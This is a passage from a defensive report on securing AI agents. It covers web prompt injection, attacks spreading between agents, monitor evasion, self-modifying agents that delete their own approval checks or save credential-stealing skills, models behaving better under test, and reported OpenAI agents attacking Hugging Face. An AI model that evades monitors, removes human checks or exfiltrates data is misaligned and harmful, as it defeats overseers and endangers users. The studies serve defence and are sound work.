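An attacker who can use the same model can also make hundreds of failed attempts on their own account, then send the victim only the text that worked. In the Gray Swan competition, at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The victim may therefore see only one attempt, with a high chance of success, so a limit on suspicious messages would not help.

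The formula is more useful for untargeted attacks, such as hostile text that many agents happen to read. Against a determined attacker, it is safer to follow David C's advice and assume that an attempt will eventually succeed.

### Attacks on the public web

Two studies searched for real prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of them, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or about 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 known phrases. Checking the matches confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. That is about one page in 124,000, so an agent reading 1,000 random pages a week would find one about every two and a half years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can write a page for the searches a particular agent is likely to make.

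Site owners placed about 80% of these injections on their own sites. Some wanted to protect their content or identify AI visitors, and others wanted to improve their reputation. When cases from two other sources are included, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

The researchers also tested 13 models on summarizing pages that contained such text. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. A team can reduce the risk from simple attacks by keeping the markup that separates visible text from comments. The travel assistant in the Forcepoint demonstration had lost this markup.

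Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, used Gemini to sort the results and then had people check them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI agents stay away and a page that sent visiting agents an endless stream of text. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

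The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

Both studies probably missed the most skillful attacks, because they searched for familiar phrases. Several successful attack texts in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues contained no such phrase and looked like ordinary company policies. Google's search also left out most social media, and neither study covered private email, the route used in EchoLeak. The evidence shows that crude attempts are already common, but it is of little use for estimating how often targeted attacks occur.

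### How compromise passes between agents

One compromised agent can affect others if they read what it writes. Yang and colleagues describe a "Viral Agent Loop", in which an agent reads hostile text and uses its ordinary tools to copy that text somewhere else. Another agent retrieves the copy and does the same. This requires no flaw in the agents' code. In Morris II, a research demonstration they cite, an email assistant leaked information from its context and forwarded the hostile message with its normal mail tool.

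Whether such an attack grows depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. Suppose its messages reach 20 agents and 8% of them pass the attack on. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.6 more on average, and the attack spreads. Cutting the number of recipients to 10 lowers this average to 0.8, and the attack will probably die out. Limiting automatic messages can therefore stop an outbreak even if it doesn't protect every agent.

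Shared documents and code repositories can spread an attack more slowly. A compromised agent saves the hostile text in a company wiki, and other agents read it weeks later. As with injections stored in persistent memory, deleting the original would not remove the copy, and investigators need records that link what one agent wrote to what others read.

An attack can also gain access as it spreads from one agent to another. In the earlier invoice example, the coordinating agent passed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent. A request should therefore carry a record of the outside content that influenced it, and the receiving agent should give the request no more authority than the original user had.

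The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face spread harmful behavior among themselves without an outside attacker. A company that checks only what comes in from outside would miss this kind of influence.

### Filters, monitors and checks on actions

Filters are well suited to the crude attacks that researchers have found on the web. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections, so a simple filter that recognized those templates would catch most of them. But adaptive attacks beat every filter that Nasr and colleagues tested, including combinations of several. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate text, because a hostile instruction can look exactly like a real policy or a vendor's request.

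Monitoring the agent's final answer is a weak defense, since a successful attack can include instructions to hide what happened. A monitor should examine the tool calls. Many proposals use a second model for this, but Yang and colleagues warn that a second model that reads the same context will be vulnerable to the same hostile text. Their own proposal also relies on a second model, a supervisor that would check the planned call, its arguments and the origin of the request before the call runs. The supervisor would be safer if it received only the user's request, the proposed call and labels for the sources, without the hostile text.

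Even this check could fail if the planned action looks relevant to the task. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was particularly good at making an unrelated tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. MELON, which also checks actions, looks for tool calls that the agent makes even without the user's request. The adaptive search got around it with text that triggered the harmful call only when the user's real request was present.

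Rules in ordinary code, such as a list of approved vendors, avoid this problem because they apply regardless of what any text says. A rule can also require approval for messages to new recipients once the agent has read text from a stranger. These rules resemble the designs that keep untrusted data away from the agent's plan. Both have to be written in advance, but a team can add the rules to an existing agent.

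Checking actions one at a time can also miss an attack made of individually harmless steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all normal maintenance tasks, but together they can form a ransomware attack, in which the attacker demands payment for the decryption key. A check should therefore evaluate recent actions together, including those from other sessions. It also has to run before any irreversible action, because a later alert can't recover a payment or stolen passport details.

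## After deployment: agents that change themselves

Checks on an agent's actions are easier to get right when the agent stays the same. But some agents rewrite their own instructions, add skills or retrain their models as they work. A hostile web page or a badly chosen measure of success can then change the agent used in every later session.

### What counts as self-modification

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, set three conditions for what they call a self-evolving agent:

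- Feedback directs the changes. A rating, a test score or the agent's own critique determines what it keeps, so saving every interaction doesn't qualify.
- The changes last across sessions.
- The agent makes them without a person approving each one, although people may set overall limits.

| System | Directed by feedback | Lasts across sessions | No approval of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions | No | No | No |
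| Agent that adds to its memory without feedback, such as MemGPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that developers tune with human ratings, such as InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that trains on answers it has scored itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that stores lessons from its own attempts, such as Reflexion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that writes its own tools, such as Voyager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
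| Agent that rewrites its own code, such as Gödel Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A small design choice can move a product down this table. A travel agent that stores every booking meets the last two conditions. If it keeps only the booking methods that employees rated well, it meets all three.

Lin and colleagues describe the agent at step t by four components:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

Here M is the model's weights, not memory as in the earlier formulas. C is the text the model reads, including instructions, curated memories and worked examples. T is the set of tools and skills the agent can run. W is the surrounding structure, such as the program that determines which component runs next. Written instructions for booking a trip belong to C, while a program that carries out the same steps in a fixed order belongs to W.

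Each round of change follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τₜ is the agent's recent experience and rₜ is the feedback on it. An attacker doesn't need direct access to θ, because anyone who can influence τ or r has some influence over the next version. In agents that redesign themselves, part of f belongs to W, so one change can alter how the agent makes later changes.

### One round of change

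The process has five stages. Suppose a company lets its travel agent write skills and rates it by how much money it saves.

1. **Bootstrap.** The company chooses the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and decides what the agent may change. A supplier could introduce a backdoored model or skill here, and later versions would inherit it.
2. **Propose.** The agent reviews its recent bookings and drafts a skill that checks a certain discount service first. Employees, website owners and tool suppliers can all influence the draft, because the agent's logs contain their text.
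3. **Evaluate.** The agent, another model or an automatic test scores the draft. An attacker can falsify the ratings, or simply make the harmful skill useful enough to score well.
4. **Commit.** The agent saves the skill to its library. The skill now outlasts the session without any further action by the attacker, and other agents that share the library receive it too.
5. **Serve.** The agent uses the skill on real trips. Most of the harm appears here, and the logs of these trips feed the next round.

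The skill enters during post-deployment learning and causes harm at runtime. But the company could have prevented the harm at design, when it decided to let the agent save code without review, so design is the better choice of entry stage.

### The matrix of modules and stages

Lin and colleagues cross these five stages with five modules, one for each component of θ and one for groups of agents that learn from each other. The table gives one of their threats for each of the 25 cells, in simplified form:

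| Module | Bootstrap | Propose | Evaluate | Commit | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | Backdoored model | Corrupted training data | Model learns to look safe in tests | Compression weakens safety training | Jailbreaks |
| Text (C) | Poisoned starting memory | New false memory | Manipulated relevance scores | Later agents inherit poisoned memory | Leaked instructions |
| Tools (T) | Excessive permissions | Unsafe new tool | Scores favor dangerous tools | Harmless tools combine harmfully | Hostile tool results |
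| Structure (W) | Vague limits on change | Removed safety filter | Workflow exploits a flaw in the score | Safety checks weaken gradually | New structure bypasses monitors |
| Group | Compromised first agent | Agents share harmful knowledge | Competition favors unsafe agents | Hostile agent copies itself | Agents collude |

A team can use the matrix as a list of questions to consider. Without it, few people would think to ask who can falsify the ratings that the travel agent learns from.

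The severity ratings are less useful. Lin and colleagues rate 17 cells as critical (meaning that no effective defense exists), seven as high and one as partly mitigated. These are their own judgments, and their method explains what to look for in each cell but not how to score it. The paper also labels the structure row inconsistently. The abstract counts the whole row as critical, while the ratings figure puts it at a separate "catastrophic" level. A company should rate the cells again for its own agent, since much of the first row matters little for an agent that never changes its weights.

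### Lasting effects from ordinary access

To plant lasting code in a product, an attacker traditionally had to compromise something before delivery, such as a package or a model. An ordinary user could usually disrupt only their own session. Self-modification removes much of this difference because the agent turns what it reads into a new component. Lin and colleagues use the term "tier compression" for this effect, in which a person who can only type into the chat window may achieve a lasting change that once required access to the supply chain.

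The attack lasts longer but does not necessarily affect more installations. A poisoned package can affect every customer who installs it, while one user's message affects a single installation unless the agents share what they learn. If they do, the attack can spread widely. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which ClawWorm, an attack that spreads itself between agents, succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials.

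The change must also pass evaluation, so the attacker can't be sure of success. The MINJA attack on shared memory had already shown that ordinary queries can have lasting effects on other users. Self-modification extends the problem from stored examples to executable code and model weights.

### Safeguards that the agent can edit

Suppose the travel agent's own workflow asks a manager to approve any booking over $1,000. Waiting for approval sometimes means losing a cheap fare, which lowers the agent's score. While looking for a better workflow, the agent tries a version without the approval step, gets a higher score and commits it. The agent has then removed a human check without being attacked or intending to escape control.

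Security checks normally work because the program being checked can't change them. If the safeguard belongs to W, the same process that improves the agent can weaken the safeguard. Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse". It also makes later audits unreliable. An auditor who compares the travel agent's bookings with its current rules will find no violation, because the rule about managers no longer exists.

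A safety test has a similar limit because it covers only the version the team tested, and the agent may have changed by the next day. The argument holds for any check inside the editable part of the agent, but it doesn't show how often agents remove their safeguards. That depends on whether the feedback penalizes the safeguard and whether the agent can access it.

### Hermes and OpenClaw

Lin and colleagues compared two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, using versions current in June 2026 and GPT-5 as the model for both. The ClawHavoc campaign targeted OpenClaw's skill marketplace.

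Hermes regularly runs a background review that turns recent conversations into executable skills and saves those skills without asking the user. It has a security scanner for skills that users install from its hub, but by default the scanner does not check skills that the agent writes. OpenClaw holds proposed changes in a queue until the user approves them. It learns through an optional plugin, which stores lessons as data that cannot run as code.

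The researchers wrote 40 attack scenarios, ten each for integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each one three times.

| Route into the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Hermes, background review without a scan | All 40 payloads persisted in every run |
| Hermes, hub installation with a scan | The scanner blocked one payload and flagged three others in only some runs |
| OpenClaw, approval queue | All 40 payloads waited for the user's approval |

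In one scenario, Hermes read a document with hidden instructions to send out credentials. The background review then wrote a skill that seemed to validate login tokens but also sent them to an outside address. The rewriting made the hostile request look like an ordinary utility, and the scanner missed it even on the route that was scanned.

The result of 40 out of 40 is less surprising than it sounds, because nothing on that route was supposed to reject a skill. It does show that GPT-5, which performed the review, didn't reliably refuse to write harmful skills. The figure measures how often harmful skills were saved, and a saved skill does damage only if the agent later selects and runs it.

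The scanner's score also depends on the choice of scenarios. In one, a user confides that work is stressful, and Hermes creates a skill that tracks signs of the user's emotional state. That is a serious privacy problem, but the skill need not contain anything a scanner would recognize as malicious code. The result of 1 in 40 therefore doesn't show how well the scanner detects ordinary malware.

OpenClaw's result is incomplete for a different reason. Its queue held all 40 payloads for approval, but the researchers don't report how many a real user would have approved. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, developers rarely refused dangerous ones. Because of the queue, OpenClaw also fails the condition that an agent change itself without approval of each step. The experiment therefore compares an agent that modifies itself with one that mostly proposes modifications.

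Some of the paper's figures conflict. Hermes has four active matrix cells and OpenClaw has two in one part of the paper, but the counts are seven and two in another. The claim that Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many comes from the second pair. The conclusion's figure for the scanner, five of eight payloads blocked, also doesn't match the main result.

Hermes and OpenClaw differ in approval, scanning, storage format and the removal of private data from memory, so comparing them can't isolate a causal relationship between the design of self-modification and security, as Lin and colleagues write that it does. Researchers could separate these causes by switching on one control at a time in Hermes and repeating the attacks. The existing results still demonstrate that a scanner on one route doesn't protect another, and any team can check whether its own agent has this weakness.

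### Harm without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies "misevolution", in which agents become less safe through their own learning. Its tests cover changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow. Shao and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, first without the strategies and then with them in its context. Its refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower with the strategies.

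In another case, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary coding tasks. The best version generated three answers and combined them. Although this looked harmless, the combining step favored detailed answers, so when a user asked for malware, it could pick a working program over a crude simulation.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past actions and the feedback they had received. In a medical case, reassurance had previously received good feedback, so the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without memory, the agents made no unsafe choices in these cases.

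The table includes a simple remedy for each problem. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
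| Coding strategies in memory | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Customer histories in memory | Made an unsafe choice | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

In the coding experiments, no attacker influenced what the agents learned, but someone still had to ask for a harmful program. Comparing results with and without the strategies also doesn't separate the effect of what the agent had learned from the effect of adding a lot of coding advice to its context. Researchers could separate the two by adding coding advice of the same length that did not come from the agent's experience.

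The customer histories are closer to a case of harm arising without an attacker, but the researchers wrote them to contain a misleading link between an action and good feedback. The 71.8% rate measures how readily models follow such a pattern once it exists, not how often the pattern would arise in normal use.

In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent remained stable for the first 50 of 100 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and came to associate refunds with success. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Each check used only ten queries, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the change can be traced in the logs to the highly rated refund.

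Tools can also become unsafe when an agent reuses them. In each of 25 tests, the agent first did a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save a tool it made. It then got a similar task where the same method might be dangerous, such as extracting an archive that could overwrite system files. On average, the eight models tested handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The researchers built each test around a known type of vulnerability, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge even though it was also one of the tested models. The rate is therefore a poor estimate for everyday work, though the problem is realistic.

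*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes similar memory and tool tests. It follows Shao and colleagues in using "attack success rate" for the share of unsafe responses in the memory tests, even though those tests involve no attacker.

### Newer evidence on changes that spread

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of 683 papers, cites newer evidence that experience from harmless tasks can reduce the safety of agents that use the web or control a physical or simulated body. In another study, EvoBreak, individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent retrieved them together, like the fragments in the MemPoison benchmark.

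SkillMisevo-Bench tests a related problem in skills. It saves versions of an agent's skill library as it changes, then rebuilds the final test from the exported skill files. This lets researchers distinguish an agent that wrote an unsafe skill from one that later found and used it.

Several newer attacks exploit the learning process. PoisonedEvolution gives an agent examples of past work that look useful and common enough to turn into a skill. In EVOMAL, the agent imitates a planted skill, saves its own version under a new name and retrieves it for later tasks. SkillJack shows that harmful behavior can remain after someone deletes the records it came from. An investigator who searches only for the original name or text could miss both the renamed copy and the remaining behavior.

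Chen, Feng and colleagues draw a useful rule from this literature: "Utility does not authorize promotion." For example, a cheap hotel booking through a discount service is evidence about one trip, but a rule that sends every employee to that service has a much wider effect and needs separate permission. The survey supports many of the concerns in the matrix, but doesn't confirm them fully independently, because Lin is also one of its authors.

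### Putting safeguards beyond the agent's reach

The strongest defense is to keep critical limits out of θ. The travel agent's spending limit can sit in the payment service, under an account the agent can't edit. Its credentials and logs, the scanner's settings and the approval queue can be protected the same way. Lin and colleagues compare this to hardware that prevents a program from changing protected memory.

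A team can check this by listing every file, setting and service that the agent can write to, including through its tools. Any safeguard on that list needs to move somewhere the agent can't write to, and the evaluator should be kept there too. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agent and its evaluator change together. In such a system, a complete record of the agent's updates might not reveal its drift, because the standard for accepting them may have drifted as well.

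A limit set outside the agent controls only the effects that its designers anticipated. A payment cap would prevent a $20,000 refund but not a growing habit of giving unnecessary $40 refunds. Catching that habit requires checking what the agent learns.

### Review before a change becomes permanent

Chen, Feng and colleagues separate whether an update is useful from whether it is authorized. In their model, an agent proposes several changes and always has the option of making none. It commits a change only if an authorization check permits it, however well the change scored. A reward threshold is therefore a weak safeguard, since the refund lesson came with a high rating and would probably pass.

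Many systems test whether a new skill works, but a working skill can still be unsafe. For example, a skill that books flights correctly but also sends passport numbers to a stranger could pass a test that checks only the bookings. In the comparison by Badhe and colleagues, Voyager and SkillRL run unit tests before saving a skill, AutoSkill and EvoSkill use a language model as a judge, and Skill0 has no check.

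A reviewer needs to see the exact change, the experience that led to it and any new access it would give the agent. Running new code in a sandbox and recording its attempted connections would help detect rewritten attacks like the one in Hermes, since a harmless description doesn't hide a connection to an unknown address. Code that waits for a particular trigger could still appear harmless during the test.

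To keep approval requests rare, a team could let the agent save a confirmed seat preference automatically, but require approval for new code, new permissions and general rules based on one customer's experience. Changes of the same kind need the same check, whether they come from a registry, a user or the agent itself.

### Testing for gradual and sudden change

Regression tests check whether a new version can still do what an earlier one did. For the travel agent, the tests should include ordinary bookings, requests it must refuse, and actions that need approval. The agent must not be able to edit the tests or learn from their answers.

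The team should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. Lin and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which safety compliance falls by 1% with each version:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

This example assumes, without measured data, that each new version of an agent is 1% less compliant than the one before. If the original agent passed all 100 tests, its first successor would fail about one, which could easily be chance, and the fiftieth would fail about 39. Comparing neighboring versions might never trigger an alert, while comparing the latest version with the original would make the decline obvious.

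Monthly testing isn't enough because an agent can change suddenly, as the refund agent did after one rewarded event. It is better to run a short set of tests before committing each change and a longer set regularly. Remedies also need testing, since every remedy in the table above helped but none restored the original level of safety.

### Rolling back a bad change

To roll back a change, a team needs a saved copy of the earlier version and a record of what changed. Hermes passes approved skills to other agents without version-controlled rollback or a record of where each skill came from. Neither Hermes nor OpenClaw makes learned skills or memories expire, so a bad change can last indefinitely.

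Suppose the travel agent saved a harmful skill in version 12 and the company discovers it in version 30. Restoring version 11 removes the skill and everything the agent built on it, but discards 19 changes, most of which may have been useful. Deleting only the harmful skill keeps the other changes, but leaves any copies, summaries or workflow rules derived from it. Provenance records let the company find and delete those too, as long as summarizing doesn't erase the records.

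If the hostile document or misleading rating that led to a bad skill remains in the agent's logs, the next review may recreate the skill even after the team removes it. The team should therefore quarantine the experience behind a bad change and pause learning until it has finished the repair.

There is little evidence on how well recovery works in practice. Chen, Feng and colleagues found few studies that repaired the later changes that stemmed from a harmful one, or that tested the agent again after it resumed learning. They point out that one success is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place from which the influence could return. Confirming only that the original file was deleted is therefore not enough.

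### Limiting what may change

A company can avoid some of these problems by allowing fewer kinds of change. The travel agent might be allowed to update seat preferences in C but not to create code in T, rewrite its workflow in W or retrain M. It would learn less, but a successful injection could not become an executable skill. False preferences could still cause harm, so each stored preference would need a recorded source and an expiry date.

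The number of changes also needs a limit. In one Hermes scenario, a user asked for a skill that improved all the other skills. Each improvement could trigger another review and more new skills, which would use up storage and slow the system down. A daily limit on changes would contain this loop even if nobody had predicted it.

Permissions also have to account for changes to the agent. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model by Zhang and Zhang in which each permission has an absolute limit on what it allows and a separate limit on how the agent can change before the permission lapses. Permission to book flights could remain valid after the agent records a new seat preference but lapse when its payment skill changes, even if the spending limit stays the same. The company would then have to approve the changed agent before it could book again.

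### Why weight changes are harder to undo

A person can read a new instruction, compare it with the old one and delete it. Changes made by training are harder to inspect and remove because they are spread across many numerical weights, which together affect many behaviors. If a hostile conversation enters the training data and influences the next version of the model, deleting the conversation afterwards leaves the changed weights in place.

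A team that saved the old weights can restore them exactly, although Lin and colleagues call weight changes irreversible. The team usually can't remove one bad lesson while keeping everything else the model learned at the same time or later. Restoring the old weights is like restoring version 11 of the travel agent, except that the team can't inspect the discarded changes and add the good ones back individually.

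Safety training seems particularly easy to disturb. Lin and colleagues cite research that found safety depends on about 3% of a model's parameters, and other work in which a few harmless training examples weakened a model's refusals. In tests by Shao and colleagues, every model that trained on data it had generated itself scored lower on safety afterwards, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Adding safety training after this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

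For now, most companies can avoid the problem because deployed models' weights usually stay fixed. A company that lets an agent train itself should save the weights and training data for each version, and test a separate copy before it replaces the live one. Storing a lesson as text is safer than training it into the weights if both work equally well.

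## Revising the threat model when the agent changes

A threat model describes an agent as it was at the time of writing. That description can become false when the agent modifies itself, but also when a developer adds a tool, a manager grants a permission or a supplier replaces the model.

### Events that reopen the threat model

Few teams could repeat the whole analysis after every change. It is more practical to reopen only the threats that depend on what changed:

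| Event | Threats to reopen | Where the change shows up |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Those whose defense relies on the model's judgment | Release notes, version name |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | The tool's own threats, and its combinations with existing tools | Code changes, hashes of tool descriptions |
| New data source | Prompt injection and memory poisoning through that source | Connection settings |
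| New permission or credential | Every threat that could make use of it | Access-management logs |
| New memory rule | Memory poisoning, especially how many sessions and users it can reach | Code changes, memory settings |
| Change the agent made to itself | The same threats as if a person had made the change, plus any that rely on the evaluator | The agent's update log |
| Another system starts relying on the agent | Threats to the agent's output, which can now do more harm | The other system's design, new callers in the logs |
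| Incident or near miss | That threat, and any other that rests on the same assumption | Alerts, complaints, news from other companies |
| Expired assumption | Every threat that relies on it | The date in the threat record |

In the refund example, code enforces the $50 limit, so a new model can't affect it, but the team has to retest whether the model obeys the written rule about returned items. GPT-5's results in the INFUSE tests showed that a larger model isn't always safer.

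Adding a tool also requires checking only the combinations that include it. Ten tools form 165 pairs and groups of three, and an eleventh adds 55 (10 pairs and 45 groups of three).

Events outside the agent can also call for revising the threat model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent whose owner checks its permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains its power to change contracts and approve payments. The agent's permissions were too broad from the start, but the possible damage grew as other systems came to depend on it.

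Another company's incident can be just as informative, as OpenAI's disclosure was for Anthropic. Assumptions about attackers also need an expiry date, since attackers get stronger models too.

### What to record for each threat

A team can only reopen the right threats if it has written down what each conclusion depends on. A record for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
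| Threat | A customer persuades the agent to draft refunds for items they never returned |
| Entry stage | Design, because only the tool's description contains the return rule |
| Harm stage | Runtime |
| Assumptions | An employee checks each draft against the returns database, and the agent has no other way to make a payment |
| Owner | The manager of the refunds team, who can switch the agent off |
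| Test | Every month and after each model change, submit 20 drafts for unreturned items and count the approvals |
| Sign of failure | Employees approve drafts within seconds, or a refund has no matching return |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the number of refunds doubles |

The test shows how well employees checked 20 drafts on one occasion, while the sign of failure comes from payment records, which cover every refund between tests.

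An assumption is useful only if something could show it to be false. "The sandbox is secure" is too vague to check. "Agents can only download packages from the package service" is better, because a single message left there by an agent would disprove it. OpenAI had assumed roughly this, and about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff saw agents exchanging messages. Each sign of failure therefore needs someone responsible for acting on it. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests two more signs a team could monitor, which are whether an agent's current objectives differ from the approved ones and whether its actions differ from its stated intentions.

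These records can become outdated too. Jenkins and colleagues note that documentation often stops matching even ordinary software. A team can slow this by keeping each record short and storing it beside the code or settings it describes, so that a reviewer sees both when either changes.

### TITO: threat modeling in the software pipeline

Some of this work can run automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), a free, open-source tool for doing this. Leath built TITO and Huang created MAESTRO, the method it uses, so both had an interest in describing it favorably.

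TITO reads an agent's source code without running it:

1. It lists assets, such as databases and secret keys, and the data flows between them.
2. It looks for signs of an agent, such as calls to a model, lists of tools, stored memory and channels between agents, and assigns them to MAESTRO's layers.
3. It follows data across those layers, for example from a user's message through the model to a command on the server.
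4. It reports the threats with their severity, the code involved and suggested fixes.

The main example is an assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. Its most useful finding was a chain of weaknesses in which users' messages reached the model unchecked, the model's output went straight to the tools, and the tools had no permission checks. The assistant also saved its conversations, so one injection could affect later sessions. According to Leath and Huang, an ordinary code scanner would flag the function that runs commands but miss that a model reading untrusted text chooses the command.

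In a software pipeline, TITO scans each pull request (a proposed code change) and posts its findings as a comment. It can block the change if it finds a threat above a chosen severity. It can also compare the new code with the existing code and report only the threats the change adds or alters. A developer who gives the agent a new tool then sees what the tool exposes before the change takes effect.

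### False alarms and missed threats

Leath and Huang don't report how many of the nine threats were real, how many others TITO missed or how its list would compare with an experienced analyst's. They also don't name the assistant, so nobody else can repeat the scan.

Even the most severe finding is doubtful. TITO flagged as critical that the assistant sends its OpenAI key to an outside address in a request header. Programs normally authenticate to a hosted model this way, so if the address belongs to OpenAI, the finding is a false alarm. Leath and Huang don't say whose address it is.

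After scanning the code of dozens of agents, they found critical threats in every agent with tools. They attribute this to how such agents work, which is plausible, but a warning that applies to every agent with tools can't help a team tell whether its own is safer than most. TITO also recommended 204 fixes for the example, about 23 per threat, though it ranks them.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a tool is fairly accurate. Suppose developers propose 500 changes a year, and 10 of them introduce a serious threat. A tool that catches 80% of the dangerous changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise 57 alarms, 49 of them false, and miss two dangerous changes. A team can estimate these rates for its own code by running the tool on past changes, including some known to have introduced a weakness and some the team has reviewed thoroughly.

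Reporting only new threats cuts down on repeated warnings, but it treats everything already in the code as accepted. If the first scan missed a threat, or found one that nobody fixed, later comparisons may never report it. The team should therefore run full scans from time to time. It should also require a person's approval for any change to the file that controls the scan, because a coding agent with access to that file could lower the severity threshold or remove the scan.

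### Changes that code review can't see

TITO focuses on the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. Leath and Huang write that covering the other four will require information from outside the application's code, such as infrastructure settings and monitoring data. Without any pull request, a remote tool server can rewrite its tool descriptions, an administrator can widen a permission, and content from a hostile web page can enter the agent's memory. To catch these changes, the team needs alerts from the other sources listed in the table of events.

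Reading code also reveals little about how a model will behave. Leath and Huang claim that a developer who edits the agent's standing instructions can tell whether the edit makes prompt injection more likely. A scan that never runs the model can't measure this, so the team has to attack the edited agent and count how many attacks succeed.

As of February 2026, TITO could not yet detect when a threat model had gone out of date. Leath and Huang planned to add warnings for unanalyzed new capabilities, changes to tool lists, and data flows that contradict earlier assumptions.

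### Why one-time certification is insufficient

Like a scan, a certificate covers only the version that someone examined. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that one-time certification isn't enough for agents. An agent can diverge from its assessed behavior after an update, a change to its tools or a modification by its developer. It may also behave differently when it works with other agents, or behave better during a test because it recognizes the test. In those last two cases, the certificate may be misleading from the day it is issued.

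They call for continuous auditing but say that the techniques for doing it at scale are still at an early stage. They also leave open who should watch for changes in behavior, who may suspend an approval, and what evidence would justify a new assessment. A company can answer the first two questions for its own agents by assigning people to those roles.

If an agent passed 98 of 100 safety tests when the company approved it and passes 93 now, the drop could be due to chance. A drop from 980 to 930 in 1,000 tests almost certainly isn't, provided the tests are independent. The company should decide how many tests to run and how large a drop will trigger a reassessment before it sees any results.

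Jenkins and colleagues also suggest setting fixed rules for certain actions and leaving the rest of the agent's behavior flexible. This reduces continuous auditing because an auditor can check a rule such as a payment limit once, then again only when its code or settings change.

### The cost and privacy of continuous auditing

Under the joint guidance, operators should monitor an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning and actions. According to the guidance, the resulting logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. Reading them may also cost far more than storing them. If an agent runs 1,000 sessions a day and each takes a person two minutes to review, full review takes about 33 hours of work a day. The guidance recommends combining human review with automated analysis.

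Jenkins and colleagues point out that the automated auditor may itself be an AI system that needs auditing. They add that security discussions often overlook the computing demands and environmental impact of monitoring, which they call substantial but don't estimate.

Their privacy objection is harder to answer. Records detailed enough to explain an agent's mistake can amount to surveillance of its users. A medical agent's audit trail, for example, may contain intimate facts about patients that other people with access could use for their own purposes. The threat model should therefore list the logs as an asset. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access by role, disclosing only what is needed for a particular investigation, and setting different retention periods for routine data and for evidence that regulators need.

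An investigator often doesn't need the most private text. To investigate an injection from a hotel page, a company needs the page and the tool calls and memory records that followed, but it could replace the traveler's passport number with a code. Separating private details from the evidence is harder when the hostile text arrives in a private email.

### Official advice

Most of the official material specific to agents is advice. NIST is planning control overlays, which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST project page updated on October 20, 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases, but the only draft on the page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project because a September executive order directed federal agencies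 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Fourteen months after publishing the concept paper, NIST still has no overlay for agents.

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is available now and much more specific. It advises organizations to:

- use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks;
- model threats when planning a deployment, using current lists such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS;
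- check an agent's authorization at every request instead of only when it starts;
- have outsiders regularly review the parts of the system with high privileges;
- update their risk models as attacks change.

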